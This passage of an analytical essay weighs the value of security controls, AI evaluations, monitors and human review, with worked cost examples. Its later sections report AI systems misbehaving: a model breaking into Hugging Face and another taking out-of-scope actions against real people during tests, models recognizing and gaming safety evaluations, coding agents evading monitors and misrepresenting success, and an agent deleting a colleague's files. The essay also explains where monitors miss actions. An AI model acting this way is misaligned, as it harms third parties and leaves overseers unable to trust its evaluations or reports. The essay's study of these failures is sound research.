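| Only those with a benefit rating of 5 | 44 | 158 | 122 | 36 |

(Value does not always equal benefit minus cost, because the researchers discarded the extremes separately for each column.)

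The best 50 precautions keep 72 of the 86 points of value, or 84%. Requiring at least one precaution from each of the standard's 14 categories made almost no difference. The 44 precautions in the last row did poorly because many of them are expensive. The Defense Department itself seems to have given them their top rating, since the six experts rated their benefit at only 3.58 on average. Barnir and colleagues take the row as evidence that looking at benefit alone is not sensible.

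However, the best 50 provide only 51% of the full list's protection (178 of 351 benefit points), at 40% of the cost. Barnir and colleagues write that a more focused approach can achieve the majority of the risk reduction, but by their experts' ratings that majority is very thin. The 84% also makes the short list look slightly better than it is, because precautions with negative value lower the full list's total. Dropping only those precautions would give a firm 93 points of value, of which the best 50 keep 77%.

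The result changed little when the researchers left out each expert in turn or kept the extreme ratings. The value of the best 50 stayed between 66 and 76, and 41 to 44 of the original 50 remained on the list each time. This shows that the experts broadly agree, but because they work with the same standard, they could also share the same mistakes. The correlation between the experts' benefit ratings and the Defense Department's was 0.48. Barnir and colleagues call that very high, but one set of ratings accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other.

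### The trouble with subtracting ratings

Subtracting cost from benefit assumes that a point of one is worth a point of the other, and nothing in the survey establishes this. If a benefit point is worth two cost points, the same 50 precautions keep 57% of the total value rather than 84%. If a cost point is worth one and a half benefit points, the full list has a negative total, and contractors would be better off adopting none of the precautions than all of them.

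The method also assumes equal steps between ratings. Suppose the ratings from 1 to 5, for both benefit and cost, stand for $10,000, $30,000, $100,000, $300,000 and $1 million. A precaution with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 4 has a value of 1, and is worth $700,000 after costs. One with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 has a value of 2, but is worth only $90,000 after costs. Barnir and colleagues repeated their analysis with a three-point scale and got nearly the same answer, but that scale has equal steps too, so that repeat does not test this assumption.

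Some of the ties in their results look odd for this reason. Scanning systems for vulnerabilities and hiding a password as the user types it both get a value of 1.25, though scanning has a benefit of 4.5 and a cost of 2.75, while hiding the password has a benefit of 2.25 and a cost of 1.

Adding up the values also ignores overlap and dependency. The best 50 include an alert for when the logging system fails (value 1.5) but leave out creating and keeping the logs (value −0.5), so a contractor that followed the list exactly would buy an alert for a logging system it did not have. Léveillé and Jaskolka's dependency rules would prevent this.

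Barnir and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They have a fair defense of using a simpler model, which is that earlier researchers built elaborate optimization methods but did not supply them with realistic data. For a small contractor, six informed opinions are probably a better guide than treating all 110 precautions as equally urgent. A simple improvement would be to ask the experts for ranges in dollars and percentages, which a firm can meaningfully add and subtract.

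### Do the controls prevent harm?

Each of these methods needs estimates of how effective the controls are, and popular lists of controls offer little help. The SANS list that Fielder and colleagues used is now known as the CIS Controls. Groš (2019), in *A Critical View on CIS Controls*, looked for the research behind it and found almost none. The only public account of how the controls were selected was a web page that emphasized the prominent organizations involved. According to the same page, a State Department program cut "vulnerability-based risk" by more than 88% across 85,000 systems. Groš could not find a definition of that risk or an explanation of how it was measured. The controls may still work well, since Groš did not examine them individually, but a firm could not responsibly use the 88% figure in a ROSI calculation.

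One team of researchers tested Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme built on five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and security updates. They drew 200 known software vulnerabilities at random and checked them against four imaginary companies. Of the 137 that affected at least one company, the five controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research on which controls work, explains why the real figure is likely to be much lower. The test assumed that companies install updates promptly, which they often do not. The random sample also does not reflect the behaviour of real attackers, who only ever exploit about 5% of vulnerabilities and pick the ones that give the best results for the effort.

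*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from 45 incident reports from a security company. The researchers diagrammed the steps in each attack and marked where a control could have interrupted it. Firewalls and secure configuration were relevant in 39 incidents, malware protection in 25, access control in 22 and security updates in 19. The five controls alone would have been enough in 25 incidents when the researchers considered only the earliest steps of the attack, and in 17 when they considered its whole first phase. The other incidents needed additional measures, most often logging and monitoring or staff training.

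These figures are useful for deciding where a control might help, but they don't measure the share of attacks it would stop. All 45 attacks succeeded, so the sample contains no attacks that a firewall stopped and no firms that used the same controls and went a year without a successful attack. The researchers also already knew how each attack had unfolded when they judged what would have stopped it.

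### Separating correlation from effect

Comparing firms that have a control with firms that do not can make the control look harmful when it is not. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021 and found that firms with more controls reported more incidents. Firms often buy protection after an attack, and attractive targets have more reason to buy it, so this correlation does not show that controls cause incidents. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical relationships between security and harm are often spurious in this way.

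Gandal and colleagues addressed the problem with an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many controls a firm has but affects incidents in no other way. Their instrument was whether the firm had fully implemented a cybersecurity directive that the Israeli government issued in June 2017, well before the period the survey asked about. Of the 993 firms that knew about the directive, 384 said they had fully implemented it. These firms had an average of 15.8 of the survey's 20 controls, and 42% had dealt with an incident in the past year. The rest averaged 14.7 controls, and 49% had dealt with an incident.

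Dividing the difference in incidents (7 percentage points) by the difference in controls (1.1) suggests that each additional control lowers the chance of an incident by about 6 points. The full analysis also adjusts for the firm's size, industry and online presence. Gandal and colleagues estimate that adopting the six most basic controls cuts the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the riskiest firms, and that going from 13 controls to 18 cuts it from 81% to 58% for large firms that use cloud services.

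This is much better evidence than a raw correlation, but it depends on the directive affecting incidents only through the number of controls. The researchers interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant. A vigilant firm probably also configures its systems more carefully, so some of the effect attributed to the controls would come from general care. The survey also counted attempted attacks as incidents, and only about a tenth of the firms that reported an incident said it had done any harm. Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual controls. Their results support spending on basic security as a bundle, but a firm could not use them to choose between two items in the bundle.

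Insurance claims come closer to measuring real losses, and they allow comparisons between controls. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* combines 18 studies, 11 of them from industry. In data from Marsh, an insurance broker, firms that hardened their systems, for example by removing unneeded features, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next-best control. How quickly firms install security updates came second in several studies. Coalition, an insurer, found that firms running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim.

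Results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, vary widely. A study of Microsoft accounts found that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of a takeover by 99%, but it ranked last of eleven controls when Marsh compared whole firms. Both results could be right, because a firm that protects most of its accounts can still be attacked through the rest, and Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. The review concludes that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control.

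Claims data have the same problem with confounding, where some other difference between the firms produces the result. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a firm restore its files, so the gap probably arises because firms that use it are better prepared in general. Better preparation could also explain some of the 5.58 for hardening.

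Insurers' records of which controls a firm has are also less reliable than their statistics suggest. For *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), Nurse, Axon and colleagues held a focus group with 12 industry professionals. Participants said insurers often know little about small firms beyond what is on the application form, because long questionnaires drive customers away. The answers can also mislead. Some forms include a question about whether a firm tests its defenses every quarter, and a firm that tests more often may have to answer no.

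The findings of these claims studies also differ from the expert ratings in Barnir and colleagues' survey. The experts gave multi-factor authentication a benefit of 4.75, among the highest scores. They gave fixing system flaws promptly 3.6 and disabling unneeded programs and ports 3.25, both close to the average of 3.19. After subtracting cost, these two controls had a value of zero and missed the top 50, although updates and hardening have the best record in the field studies. This may be partly because the Defense Department's standard aims only to keep information confidential, whereas insurers also pay for ransomware that shuts a business down. Even so, a firm relying on the experts would choose very different controls from one relying on the claims, and neither source is reliable enough to justify ignoring the other.

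### What AI developers can borrow

The methods for choosing sets of controls should transfer well to AI safety, because they do not depend on what the controls are. An AI developer can include overlaps, dependencies and alternative routes in the same way. For example, if human reviewers see only the cases that a monitor flags, paying for more reviewers does not help with the cases the monitor misses. The weakest-point models, such as Ebel and Mitra's model of deterrence, suit deliberate misuse better than accidents, unless the AI system looks for ways around its restrictions.

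The effectiveness figures do not transfer to AI safety measures, because a claims ratio for hardening office networks does not measure how well a filter blocks dangerous requests. The finding that implementation matters more than adoption probably does apply, and it is a reason to distrust any comparison of AI developers that records only whether each one has monitoring. OpenAI had monitoring when its model broke into Hugging Face, but was not running it on that model.

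Expert ratings could fill some of the gap. But at the pace of Barnir and colleagues' experts, each person would need about 30 hours to rate the 831 measures in Saeri and colleagues' catalog, and the new ratings would have all the weaknesses of the original ones.

AI developers have a large advantage over security departments because they can run experiments. A company can't observe the same year both with and without a firewall. A developer can give an agent the same thousand tasks with and without a monitor, so it doesn't need an instrumental variable to estimate the monitor's effect. It can also measure overlap by running two controls on the same harmful actions and counting how many get past both. If one control misses 20% and the other misses 30%, the independence formula predicts that 6% will get past both. If the count is 15%, the pair catches 85% of the harmful actions instead of the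 predicted 94%, and the developer can use the measured figure in the optimization.

Such tests can repeat the mistake behind the 98.5% for Cyber Essentials, because the developer picks the attacks and real attackers pick different ones. The tests also leave out the probability and size of the loss, which security researchers still struggle to estimate. In *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) attribute this difficulty to underreported incidents and to attackers who change faster than the statistics. They offer an indicator for comparing organizations and do not claim it is an exact probability of attack.

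A developer with a fixed budget can tell which of two controls against the same harm prevents more loss, even if the expected loss is unknown, because that loss multiplies both catch rates equally. But to choose between a control against data leaks and one against help with weapons, the developer needs to know how likely and how large each loss is.

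## What is an AI evaluation worth?

A developer can pay to find out how likely a loss is, and evaluations exist largely for that purpose. But the information can prevent a loss only if the developer acts on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows standard practice in separating the risk analysis stage, which gathers information, from the risk mitigation stage, which reduces the risk.

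The hypothetical firm with three safety measures credited its evaluation with preventing 30% of the expected loss. That figure was a shortcut: it holds only if the firm has already decided how to respond to a bad result, and a different response would change it. A better measure is the value of information, which is how much running a test first improves the average outcome of a decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the reduction in expected loss if the decision-maker uses the signal optimally. A firm that ignores or misreads its results will get a smaller reduction.

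### A release decision

Suppose that releasing a model earns a firm $20 million if the model is safe and loses it $280 million if the model is dangerous. The firm puts the chance of danger at 10%. Releasing without a test would then be worth, on average,

0.9 × $20 million − 0.1 × $280 million = −$10 million

so the firm does not release, and earns nothing. With a perfect test it would release the model in the 90% of cases where the model is safe, for an average of $18 million. No test of this model can be worth more than that.

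A realistic test makes two kinds of error. Suppose it detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. If the firm releases only when the model passes, the average result is

0.9 × 0.9 × $20 million − 0.1 × 0.2 × $280 million = $16.2 million − $5.6 million = $10.6 million

Since the firm would otherwise earn nothing, the test is worth $10.6 million before subtracting its cost. With 50% detection, the second term grows to $14 million and the test is worth $2.2 million. The two terms cancel at about 42% detection. Below that, the firm should withhold the model even if it passes, so the test is worth nothing.

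This test is valuable even though it increases the risk. The firm would release nothing and lose nothing without the test, but with it the firm accepts an expected loss of $5.6 million in exchange for $16.2 million of expected profit. A ranking of safety measures by the share of risk they remove would therefore put the test at the bottom.

The value also depends on how likely the firm thought danger was before the test. The firm should release whenever the chance of danger is below 1 in 15, and a test is worth most when the firm's initial estimate is close to that threshold.

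| Chance of danger before testing | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | $1.4 million | $0 |
| 2% | Release | $5.6 million | $2.5 million |
| 6.7% (1 in 15) | Either | $18.7 million | $13.1 million |
| 10% | Withhold | $18.0 million | $10.6 million |
| 20% | Withhold | $16.0 million | $3.2 million |
| 30% | Withhold | $14.0 million | $0 |

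At 0.5%, the firm should release whatever the result, because acting on the test's false alarms would cost more than its detections would save. At 30%, even a pass would not justify release. The test is worth nothing in either case, because no result would change what the firm does.

### Results that change nothing

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a general version of this for agents already in use. If a firm can't adjust its repairs to an evaluation's results, because it has no engineers to spare or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the evaluation is worth nothing and the firm loses what it spent on it. They conclude that a firm can't judge its evaluation and repair budgets separately.

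Zhang and Esposito's data come from a firm's AI agent that conducts live job interviews. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. The firm changed the agent in use only three times in that period. This suggests that the firm lacked repairs more than it lacked information, although, as Zhang and Esposito point out, bundling changes into a few large releases would produce the same pattern.

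Results can also be wrong or out of date by the time somebody acts on them. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, the average score stopped rising. After correcting for this, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. They also estimate that after about five weeks without testing, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had happened. The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks, but the firm can still use the estimate to schedule tests. In their model, when sampling error is small, the best interval between tests grows with the square root of a test's cost, so a firm whose tests become four times as expensive should run them half as often.

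Before paying for a test, a firm can check whether the result could matter. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, first calculates the value of perfect information, which is the most a trial could be worth. One invented trial fails this check because it costs $200,000 and perfect information would be worth only $88,629. Another trial costs $140,000 and appears to be worth $335,104, but Srivastava also rejects the case for funding it because the framework's risk rules would forbid the planned expansion whatever the trial found.

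An actual test can be worth much less than perfect information. In another example, a firm expects a control to catch about 70% of unsafe actions and can test it with 59 planted cases. Perfect information would be worth about $1.14 million, and the test about $365,000.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports state which decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger specific actions. The capability thresholds in developers' frameworks do part of this by committing the developer to a response before the result is known.

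### How much testing a claim needs

Many of the tests a developer runs before release evaluate other safety measures, such as monitors. Developers usually plant harmful actions, called seeded attempts, and count how many the measure catches. A perfect score on a handful of attempts is weak evidence that a measure is reliable, because a monitor with a true catch rate of 90% would still catch ten out of ten about a third of the time.

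The chance that a monitor with catch rate c catches all of n independent attempts is cⁿ. At c = 0.9 and n = 29, this is 4.7%. So if a monitor catches all 29, either its catch rate is at least 90% or something has happened that had less than a 5% chance, which is what "95% confidence" means here. With 28 attempts the figure is 5.2%, just too high. Srivastava gives the numbers needed when the monitor misses a few:

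| Catch rate to support at 95% confidence | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |

If the test has no misses, the number of attempts required is roughly three divided by the miss rate the firm will tolerate. Supporting a 99% catch rate takes 299 attempts and supporting 99.9% takes 2,995, which is one reason it is hard to rule out a catastrophe by testing.

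The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and come from the same mix as real attempts. Fifty-nine rewordings of one attack are much closer to one independent attempt than to 59. As Srivastava notes, seeded attempts also can't show how common real attempts are, how often the control blocks legitimate work, or how people will adapt once they know about it.

Researchers can answer some of these questions by studying real traffic. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 coding-agent sessions for the research group Transluce. About 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of evading monitors, and about 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. The two groups may overlap, and the counts leave out any cases that the researchers' methods missed.

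However, measuring a catch rate on real traffic is slow. If 1% of actions are unsafe, a developer needs 5,900 actions to see 59 unsafe ones on average, and 7,211 for a 95% chance of seeing at least 59. The developer also learns nothing from real traffic about kinds of attack that have not happened yet. It therefore needs seeded attempts to measure the catch rate and real traffic to measure how often unsafe actions occur.

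The 80% detection rate in the release example is harder to establish because it is a share of dangerous models rather than of harmful actions. To measure it, a developer would have to deliberately train dangerous models and count how many the test detects. If the test missed none, fourteen such models would support a detection rate of 80%, and four would show that the rate is above 42%. But models made dangerous on purpose may be easier to detect than models that became dangerous by accident.

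### What evaluations cost

Compute for standard tests is cheap compared with the sums in the release example. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software bugs, and roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks. A single task cost between 8 cents and $32, depending on the model and the software around it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that one run of SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars for some models.

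Running an evaluation repeatedly adds to its cost. *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that a development cycle can include dozens of runs at several hundred dollars each. Forty runs at $500 would cost $20,000, which is a small expense for a frontier developer but a serious one for a university group. Using AI models to grade every step an agent takes costs even more. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) says that evaluation can easily consume 10% to 15% of an organization's production budget for language models, but this figure is second-hand.

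Tests of dangerous capabilities need scarcer materials and expertise. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A trial in which 50 biologists each spent five days attempting a task, half of them with the model's help, would cost $250,000 in fees, assuming each biologist charged $1,000 a day.

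A firm can judge these prices using the release example, where each extra percentage point of detection is worth $280,000. A $100,000 vulnerability then pays for itself if it raises detection by 0.4 points, and the biologists pay for themselves if they raise it by 0.9 points.

Delay can cost far more than compute. Suppose that the $20 million is a year's profit, earned evenly before a newer model replaces the current one, and that a later release does not change the chance of harm. Each month of testing then costs a twelfth of the $16.2 million expected from safe releases, or $1.35 million. The 80% test is easily worth a month's delay, but the 50% test would not be worth two months. Cutting a month from the test loses more than it saves if it lowers detection by five percentage points or more. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a new model. A firm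 that imposes such a schedule may be losing more than it saves without having calculated the tradeoff.

Testing can also cause harm directly. In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some of the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute was able to resume most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. OpenAI's model also broke into Hugging Face during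 a test. For evaluations of this kind, a firm should subtract the expected harm of the test from the value of the information.

### Models that recognize tests

A detection rate measured in a test is only useful if dangerous models behave the same way in the test as in use. They may not, because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings.

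Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% is not the share of dangerous models that the test would miss. Suspicion lowers detection only if it changes what the model does. In the release example, suppose some share of dangerous models recognize the test and behave well until it is over. Those models would set off the alarm only 10% of the time, as safe models do.

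| Share of dangerous models that hide | Actual detection rate | Average result if the firm trusts a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $10.6 million |
| 25% | 63% | $5.7 million |
| 50% | 45% | $0.8 million |
| 75% | 28% | −$4.1 million |
| 96% | 13% | −$8.2 million |

The test loses all its value once about 54% of dangerous models hide. Beyond that point, a firm that knew the true detection rate would ignore the test and lose only the price of the test. A firm that still believed the rate was 80% would keep releasing models that passed, and would do worse than if it had never tested.

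The evidence so far on how much behavior changes is thin and mixed. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task.

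Even so, a change of that size would make the test much less valuable. Suppose that the dangerous models in the release example cheat 34% of the time in use, and that the test consists of ten independent runs, with an alarm if the model cheats in any of them. The test would detect 98% of these models if they cheated as often in the test as in use, but only 52% if their cheating rate in the test fell to 7%. With false alarms still at 10%, the value of the test would drop from $15.8 million to $2.6 million. Increasing the number of runs from ten to 30 would raise detection to 89%, so the firm can recover some of the lost detection by using more compute, as long as the models still cheat occasionally during the test.

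Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they tested did worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved its results in opposite directions. A gap like this produces false alarms rather than missed dangers. If false alarms in the release example rose from 10% to 30%, the test's value would fall from $10.6 million to $7 million.

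Developers' own reports do not yet show which effect is larger. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's auditors linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse the model behaved as a result, and without one nobody can convert the 43% into a detection rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

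A firm can measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without cues that reveal the test, and by comparing test results with behavior in real use. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between test results and real use directly. Until a firm has such figures, it should calculate the value of its test at several detection rates. If the value is positive at 80% but negative at 40%, a pass alone should not justify release.

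### Evaluations as a guide to design

The release example may undervalue evaluations, because developers also use them to find out what to fix. *From More to Better* (2026) makes this point about coding agents. A test of one debugging task can help developers correct a weakness even if that weakness would never block a launch. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AISI working with companies to strengthen their safeguards. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The announcement does not show how much of this improvement came from the tests and how much from everything else the companies did.

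The reply is correct, but it does not require a different measure, because choosing what to fix is also a decision and the value of information covers it. Suppose the test shows the firm's engineers what is wrong with a model, and they can make any flagged model safe for $10 million. The test flags 17% of models. The firm can now release those models too, for a net $10 million each instead of nothing, which raises the value of the test by $1.7 million, to $12.3 million.

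This assumes that the engineers could not have made the repair without the test. If they could apply the same $10 million fix to any model, tested or not, the firm would earn $10 million without testing, and the test would add only $2.3 million. So an evaluation's value as a guide to design depends on how much it changes what engineers would otherwise know and do.

It can be hard to establish afterwards whether an evaluation affected what developers did. Zhang and Esposito describe an episode in which reviewers of the interviewing agent also scored unreleased versions. Their average overall rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 while engineers were reworking how the agent reconnected dropped calls. The engineers reversed one of the changes, and the problem never reached job candidates. The evaluation may have helped, but the records do not show whether the engineers acted on the reviewers'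 scores or on their own tests.

A firm can also count the same benefit twice when an evaluation guides its other safety measures. If a test reveals that an agent leaks data and the firm adds a monitor in response, the test and the monitor together prevent the leaks. The firm should therefore compare whole plans, such as testing first and buying a monitor only if the agent fails, or buying the monitor straight away. Suppose a perfect test costs $50,000 per agent, a monitor costs $300,000, and half of the firm's agents need one. Testing first would then cost $200,000 per agent on average and prevent the same losses as monitoring every agent. If nine in ten agents needed a monitor, testing first would cost $320,000 on average, and the firm should skip the test.

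## What do monitoring and human review buy for their cost?

Whether a firm buys a monitor straight away or only after a failed test, it needs an estimate of how much harm the monitor will stop and at what price. The same goes for human review, where the estimate also has to allow for how many actions the reviewers have time to see. If they check a random sample of an agent's actions before those actions take effect,

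share of unsafe actions caught = catch rate × min(1, reviews per day ÷ actions per day)

The catch rate here covers only the actions that reviewers see. Multiplying it by the share of all actions they see gives the share of unsafe actions they stop. Suppose a team has a catch rate of 80% and can review 1,000 actions a day. It stops 80% of unsafe actions when the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, but only 40% at 2,000 and 8% at 10,000.

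### Why review can work in a pilot and fail at scale

Srivastava applies this formula to an AI agent that issues refunds, using figures invented for illustration. One refund in a hundred is unsafe, and each unsafe refund that goes through costs $200. The firm's risk limit is an expected loss of $300,000 a year. Its reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. The firm has run a pilot at 300 cases a day and wants to expand to 1,644. The table shows these two volumes and two in between.

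| Cases per day | Expected loss without review | Share that reviewers must catch | Share they do catch | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (pilot) | $219,000 | 0% | 85% | $32,850 |
| 600 | $438,000 | 32% | 85% | $65,700 |
| 920 | $671,600 | 55% | 55% | $299,300 |
| 1,644 (proposed) | $1,200,120 | 75% | 31% | $827,820 |

In the pilot, about three unsafe refunds arrive each day and the reviewers see all of them. At 1,644 cases a day, about 16 arrive, but reviewers checking 600 cases at random find only about five, and the other 11 go through. Because the risk limit is a fixed sum, reviewers need to catch a larger share of unsafe refunds as volume rises, but the share they catch falls. Above about 920 cases a day, they catch too few to stay within the limit.

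The pilot doesn't reveal this problem because, at 300 cases a day, the expected loss is below the limit even with no reviewers. Staying within the limit during the pilot therefore doesn't show that the review is effective. To meet the limit at the proposed volume, the firm would need to review 1,451 cases a day, or 88% of the total. Requiring approval for every refund would not help either, because the backlog would grow by 1,044 cases a day.

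### What the refund firm should buy

Reviewing 600 cases a day costs $394,200 a year, or $1.80 per review, and avoids $372,300 in losses. The firm would lose money on it even if it had no risk limit. Hiring more reviewers doesn't change this, because the cost of each unsafe action stopped stays the same under random sampling:

cost per unsafe action stopped = cost per review ÷ (share of actions that are unsafe × catch rate)

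For the refund firm this is $1.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.85), or about $212, to prevent a loss of $200.

Automated checks that pass suspicious cases to reviewers cost $42,568 a year and stop about 4,300 unsafe refunds, just under $10 each. The reviewers no longer spend most of their time reading harmless cases, though they are no better at reviewing than before. Srivastava compares this design with several others by net value, which is what the firm gains each year over its current manual process, after losses and the cost of the control.

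| Design | Unsafe refunds stopped | Residual loss | Cost of control | Net value | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 0% | $1,200,120 | $0 | $1,200,120 | No |
| Review 600 cases a day, let the rest through | 31% | $827,820 | $394,200 | $740,220 | No |
| Review every case, accept only 600 a day | 85% | $65,700 | $394,200 | −$21,900 | Yes |
| Audit refunds after payment | 0% | $1,013,970 | $394,200 | $992,070 | No |
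| Automated checks, people review flagged cases | 72% | $333,033 | $42,568 | $2,009,787 | No |
| The same, at 1,400 cases a day | 72% | $283,605 | $36,250 | $1,711,497 | Yes |
| The same, with a $100 cap on refunds | 72% | $166,517 | $42,568 | $1,576,244 | Yes |

The audit stops nothing because the money has already gone, but the firm recovers half of what the audit finds. Automated checks at full volume have the highest net value, about $2.01 million, but they leave an expected loss of $333,033, which is 11% over the limit. The firm can get under the limit by handling fewer cases. Capping refunds at $100 would also work if the cap halves the average loss, as Srivastava assumes.

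By the same arithmetic, the firm would need to cut volume only to 1,480 cases a day, not 1,400, at a cost of about $200,000 a year in net value. Alternatively, it could keep the full volume if the automated check caught slightly more than 88% of unsafe refunds instead of 85%. A ROSI calculation would count only the expected loss this improvement prevents, about $33,000. But the improvement would also avoid the cut in volume, so it is worth more than $200,000 a year. When a risk limit restricts how much a firm can use an agent, a slightly better monitor can be worth far more than the losses it prevents.

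### Layered checks

The 72% in the table is lower than the catch rate of either check because the firm blocks a refund only if the automated check flags it and a reviewer agrees. The automated check catches 85% of unsafe refunds, and reviewers recognize 85% of those, which gives 72%. Reviewers clear false alarms, but they sometimes approve an unsafe refund by mistake.

In a layered design, either check alone can stop the action. If each check misses 15% of unsafe refunds, independently of the other, only about 2% (15% × 15%) get through. But the reviewers must then review every case the automated check passed, which is nearly all of the 1,644, so they run out of time again.

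Layering checks also helps less when they miss the same cases. Two independent checks that each catch 90% together catch 99%. If the second catches only 30% of what the first misses, together they catch 90% + 0.3 × 10%, or 93%, and seven times as much harm gets through (7% instead of 1%).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human review with automated monitoring. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and its "auto mode" replaces most requests for the user's permission with an automated classifier. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands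 (89%).

The classifier missed 116 commands. People caught six of those, but would have caught about 16 if the two checks had been independent. Adding a person would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A firm considering adding reviewers to a monitor should use their catch rate on the cases the monitor misses, which was 5% here, and not their overall rate. Srivastava makes this a rule and gives a second check no credit for a rate measured on all attempts.

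### What monitors catch, block and cost

A monitor's catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a monitor that blocked everything would catch every attack. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares open safety classifiers and reports that one caught 95.2% of attacks but flagged 64.5% of harmless prompts, while another missed 39% of attacks.

Developers often manage this tradeoff with two stages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that errs toward blocking, followed by a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The company tested the pair on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

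| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also some of the correct ones, as the refund firm's reviewers did. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

The value of the second stage depends on how common unsafe actions are. If 100 of 10,000 actions are unsafe, the filter alone would catch 93 of them and block about 840 harmless actions, while both stages together would catch 83 and block about 40 harmless actions. The filter alone is better only if missing an unsafe action does more harm than about 77 false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, the threshold rises to about 7,800 false alarms. Anthropic limits the disruption from each false alarm by having the agent look for another way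 to do the task instead of stopping.

An independent test of the same product gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on routine maintenance jobs and recorded which actions their automated checkers approved. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but did not say whose files. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

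In 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

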